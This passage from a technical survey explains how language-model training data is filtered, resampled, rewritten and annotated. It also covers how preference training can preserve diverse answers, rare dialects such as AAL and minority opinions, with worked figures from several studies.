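GPT-3's developers avoided a fixed cutoff altogether. They drew a random number for each page and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 minus its quality score. The numbers came from a Pareto distribution, in which most values are small and a few are large. For a page with score *s*, the rule works out as

$$P(\text{keep})=\frac{1}{(2-s)^{\alpha}}$$

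A larger α makes the filter stricter. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* uses an α of 9, chosen to match the scores of the WebText pages used as good examples. *The Pile* uses an α of 3.

| Page's score | Kept with α = 9 | Kept with α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

This rule gives every page some chance of being kept, including one in a dialect or format missing from the classifier's training data. But it keeps legitimate pages and junk at the same rate when their scores are the same. If a million pages score close to 0 and 1% of them are legitimate, an α of 9 keeps about 2,000 pages, of which about 20 are legitimate. An α of 3 keeps about 1,250 legitimate pages and nearly 124,000 pages of junk.

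*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* tested this rule with α from 1 to 8, which discarded between 41% and 93% of pages. Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose and then fell as the filter became stricter, though results on several tasks were too noisy to show a trend.

The study also measured how much of the remaining text resembled books or medical abstracts. The share of book-like text held steady until the filter discarded about 60% of pages, then dropped sharply. The share resembling medical abstracts began to fall earlier. Random retention therefore did not prevent the loss of legitimate kinds of writing when the filter was strict. The study did not test dialects or opinions.

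The harm from keeping junk text depends on the size of the model. Mohri and colleagues added documents with shuffled words to a sample of Common Crawl. A model with 15 million parameters did worse with the extra text however long it trained. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with it, except when the researchers added eight times as much shuffled text as original text. Even then, its results were still improving when training stopped.

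The larger model could learn from which words appeared together, even without their order. Mohri and colleagues measured how well the models predicted ordinary web and educational text, so their results don't show whether the models learned anything about rare dialects.

### Sampling by perplexity

De la Rosa, Ponferrada and colleagues (2022), in *BERTIN*, used perplexity to set each page's chance of selection. They had 416 million Spanish web pages but only enough computing power to train on about 50 million. Their best method favoured pages near the median perplexity *m*, measured with a model trained on Spanish Wikipedia:

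$$P(\text{keep}) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\frac{\text{perplexity}-m}{m}\right)^2\right)$$

β sets how quickly a page's chance falls on either side of the median, and is unrelated to the β in preference training. In the earlier example, a page had a perplexity of 20 in WME and 35 in AAL. With a median of 20 and a β of 1, this rule would give the AAL version 57% of the WME version's chance. With a median of 30, the AAL version would have a slightly better chance.

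De la Rosa and colleagues compared models trained on pages chosen this way with models trained on a random sample of the same size. After the first stage of training, the models that used perplexity sampling scored 1.4 points higher at recognising names, 0.8 higher at recognising paraphrases and 0.5 higher at judging whether one sentence follows from another. They scored 0.1 points lower at labelling parts of speech. The paraphrase gap became much larger in the second stage, but the researchers had also changed a training setting for only some of the models, so that gap is poor evidence for the method.

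The finished models were biased toward the Spanish of Spain. They completed a sentence about catching a bus with "coger", which is normal in Spain but means "to have sex" in much of Latin America. De la Rosa and colleagues did not report whether the randomly sampled model did the same, so the bias could come from the web pages themselves. Still, the example shows that a model can have good average scores and cover regional varieties poorly.

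Perplexity sampling improves on a perplexity filter mainly by giving unusual pages a reduced chance of being kept instead of none. It is no better at identifying which pages are legitimate.

### Rewriting pages instead of discarding them

Language models can rewrite poor web pages into text that passes a quality filter. In *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model identified the purpose of each page and wrote an improved version. A quality classifier then selected the best 10% of the rewritten pages, and the researchers added them to the best 10% of the originals. About 82% of the added text came from pages that the original filter would have discarded.

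The table gives results for models with 7 billion parameters. The 22-task score is 0 for random guessing and 100 for perfect answers.

| Training text | 22-task score | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Best original pages | 42.0 | 32.6% |
| Best original and rewritten pages | 44.5 | 44.7% |
| Best pages from a crawl twice as large | 42.5 | 35.6% |

Doubling the supply of web pages helped less than adding the rewritten pages. But some of the gain may have come from the Llama model's own knowledge, since it could add explanations that the original pages lacked. At 1 billion parameters, the score was 28.9 with the best original pages alone, 28.5 with added pages that another model had only put into Wikipedia style, and 29.9 with the full rewriting method.

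The method takes a lot of computing. By a common estimate, a model needs two arithmetic operations per parameter to read a token and six to train on one. For the 7-billion-parameter experiment, just reading the 345 billion tokens of web text with the Llama model would take about eight times as much computing as the training run. Developers can spread this computing over many models by training them all on the rewritten text.

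Smaller models may be good enough to rewrite training text. In *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels*, Pieler, Bellagente and colleagues (2024) compared three sizes of Qwen model, and the one with 1.5 billion parameters produced better training text than the one with 7 billion. They had models turn web pages into questions and answers, then mixed these with the originals in equal amounts. Average test scores rose by 1.7 points for C4 and by 3.1 to 3.7 for German, Spanish and Italian web text, though the tests in those languages covered only three tasks. For FineWeb-Edu, which a strict filter had already cleaned, the average fell by 0.1.

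Rewriting could preserve a page's facts while erasing its dialect. In AAL, "she be working" means that she works regularly, so a rewriter that turns it into "she is working" changes the meaning as well as the grammar. Keeping the original alongside the rewrite would preserve the dialect, but Nguyen and colleagues mostly rewrote pages whose originals they left out.

Unusual truths face a different risk, because a model asked to improve a page may replace a surprising but correct claim with the familiar version. *RePro* (2025) tries to reduce such changes by training a rewriter with reinforcement learning to stay faithful to the original. This should help a rare fact or opinion survive, but a rewrite can preserve a page's claims and still put them in WME. *RePro* also runs a quality filter over the rewritten pages, so text that the filter rates poorly can still be removed.

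Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Pieler and colleagues report testing dialects, dissenting opinions or corrections to common myths. A simple test would be to rewrite AAL pages and have AAL speakers check which grammatical features and meanings remained.

### Labelling text instead of deleting it

A developer can also keep a page and attach a label, so that the model learns what kind of text it is. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, used labels to stop fine-tuning from narrowing a model's answers. Their method has three steps:

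1. Before pretraining, another language model adds tags to each passage, such as its topic, setting and the people it mentions. The new model learns to predict the tags and then the text.
2. During fine-tuning, each example answer also has tags. The model learns to write the answer from the tags but is not trained to predict the tags themselves.
3. When a user makes a request, the model first generates tags and then writes an answer to fit them.

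The aim is to combine two distributions. For a request *x*, an answer *y* and a set of tags *z*:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z P_{\text{pretraining}}(z\mid x)\,P_{\text{fine-tuning}}(y\mid x,z)$$

Suppose 40% of the stories in the pretraining text take place in villages, 40% in cities and 20% at sea, while 90% of the stories used for fine-tuning take place in villages. An ordinary model would learn to set about 90% of its stories in villages. A model trained with tags should keep the original proportions and learn only the writing style from the fine-tuning examples.

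Springer and colleagues measured variety across eight features of a story, including its location, genre and main character's name. A base model with 2.5 billion parameters scored 8.56. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 6.88, but the model trained with tags scored 8.30, recovering about 85% of the drop. Accuracy on nine standard tests was nearly the same, at 62.3% with tags and 62.4% without.

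The method has to begin at pretraining to have its full effect. When the researchers introduced tags only at fine-tuning, a billion-parameter model scored 7.06, compared with 7.67 for the full method and 6.64 for ordinary fine-tuning. The need to start at pretraining makes the method harder to adopt than verbalized sampling, which needs no retraining. Developers must also pay for a language model to tag the pretraining text, and the tags take up space that could have held more text.

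The method protects variety during fine-tuning, the stage where Olmo 3's Think line lost most of its range. Springer and colleagues did not test whether the variety also survives preference training. The tags preserve whatever mix of content is in the pretraining text, so they can't restore anything a filter removed before pretraining or distinguish legitimate rarities from errors.

The tags describe content but not the form of language, so this version of the method would not protect a dialect. Adding a dialect tag would not be enough, because the model learns its wording from the fine-tuning examples, which would also need to include good AAL. A tag for the position an answer takes might protect minority opinions more easily, since the model could argue for many positions in the same style. On factual questions, however, preserving the pretraining mix would also preserve popular errors.

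### Preference training that protects variety

Some methods change which answers are rewarded in preference training. Diverse preference optimisation, for example, collects several answers to each request and sorts them into good and bad, usually with a reward model. It then trains the assistant to prefer a rare good answer over a common bad one.

The method uses the reward model's scores to separate good answers from bad ones. If an AAL answer or a surprising truth wrongly gets a low score, the method will not promote it, however rare it is. The method may still do less harm than ordinary preference training, because it pushes down only common bad answers.

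In *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead checked whether each attempt at a task succeeded. They trained a small model to complete tasks in two simple games and a simulated online shop. They took a successful attempt, returned to a point partway through, and had a much larger model try different actions from there. Each new attempt continued to the end, so they knew whether it succeeded.

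Training then makes failed actions less likely and spreads probability more evenly over the successful ones. The target for each successful action is proportional to the square root of its starting probability. If two actions both work and the model initially chooses them 90% and 10% of the time, the targets are 75% and 25%. Typicality bias does the opposite, since it raises probabilities to a power greater than 1.

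The table gives averages for the three environments. Coverage is the number of different successful routes a model found, divided by its number of attempts.

| Training method | Success rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 66% | 0.36 |
| Ordinary preference training | 68% | 0.31 |
| Diverse preference optimisation, by frequency | 67% | 0.32 |
| Diverse preference optimisation, by probability | 69% | 0.33 |
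| Direct diversity optimisation | 76% | 0.40 |

The new method did best on both measures, but coverage also rises when a model succeeds more often. Dividing coverage by the success rate gives about 0.55 for fine-tuning only, 0.46 for ordinary preference training and 0.53 for the new method. The new method therefore seems to have preserved most of the variety among successful attempts without adding to it.

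That variety helped the model recover when Ko and colleagues replaced one action in a successful attempt with a different one. It recovered 75.2% of the time, compared with 69.7% after ordinary preference training.

The two versions of diverse preference optimisation barely improved on ordinary training. But Ko and colleagues adapted the method to game and shopping tasks, so this result is weak evidence about how it works for writing or opinions.

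Direct diversity optimisation is more relevant to the loss of correct but unusual answers than to the loss of rare dialects or dissenting views, because it can keep a rare solution once a check confirms that it works. It needs a task that the developer can restart partway through, which rules out many real situations. Curiosity bonuses also depend on a correctness check, but they help a model find unusual solutions, while direct diversity optimisation helps it keep several.

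Protecting minority opinions requires knowing which raters prefer which answers. Max-min training fits a separate reward model to each group of raters, then trains the assistant to raise the average reward of the worst-off group. Suppose 70% of raters are in one group and 30% in another, and the two groups rate the same three answers differently.

| Answer | Majority's reward | Minority's reward | Average over all raters | Lower of the two groups |
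|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues the majority view | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Argues the minority view | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Explains both views | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Training on the average reward favours the answer that argues the majority view, while max-min training favours the one that explains both views. Without that answer, the best max-min policy would argue each view half the time, whatever the groups' sizes. Max-min training can therefore serve Overton pluralism well but fail the distributional standard, which preference matching is meant to meet.

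Max-min training protects only the groups a developer has identified, and a small subgroup's preferences can be lost in a larger group's average. Like preference matching, it suits only questions of value, because it would protect a group's factual mistakes as strongly as its values.

### Text and ratings from the communities concerned

Speakers of a dialect can supply writing that web crawls lack and recognise legitimate text that a classifier would reject. For AAL, conversation transcripts look especially promising because Deas and colleagues found that most filters favour them over tweets and lyrics.

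Such a collection would be small beside a web crawl. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their best pages no more than four times in their main experiments, because earlier work had found that further repetition brings diminishing returns. If a community project produced 10 million tokens of transcripts and a developer used them four times, they would make up 0.004% of a corpus of 1 trillion tokens. That is more than four times the share of documents labelled AAL in FineWeb-Edu, although one figure counts tokens and the other documents. A modest project could noticeably change a corpus like FineWeb-Edu.

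Some evidence suggests that local knowledge improves filtering. Penedo and colleagues found that corpora built for a single language, often by native speakers, sometimes produced better models than their automatic pipeline did. People who checked samples from three of the smaller languages also found that the word-list filter had raised the share of pages in the right language by almost 30% in some cases. These tests measured general ability and language identification, so they don't show that community involvement protects dialects within a language.

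The most useful experiment would add community transcripts to one of two otherwise identical training runs. Researchers could then compare how well the models understand AAL and how authentic AAL speakers find each model's writing. None of the curation studies here did this.

Community ratings could also improve a reward model, but raters need to be asked clearly what to judge. AAL speakers often preferred WME for factual answers, so a reward model trained only on which answer they liked best might learn to avoid AAL. Asking raters to score accuracy, naturalness and suitability separately would help prevent this.

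Speakers also disagree with one another, as the three who read AAL texts for Deas and colleagues did. A project with only a few raters could therefore replace the preferences of a classifier's developers with those of a few community members. Collecting several opinions on each text and keeping the disagreements would reduce that risk but cost more.

Ratings from a political or religious minority can show whether an answer describes the group's views fairly, which outsiders may misjudge. But a developer still needs evidence from outside the group to determine whether its factual claims are true. The surprisingly popular rule can't replace that evidence, because it can also select a false belief.
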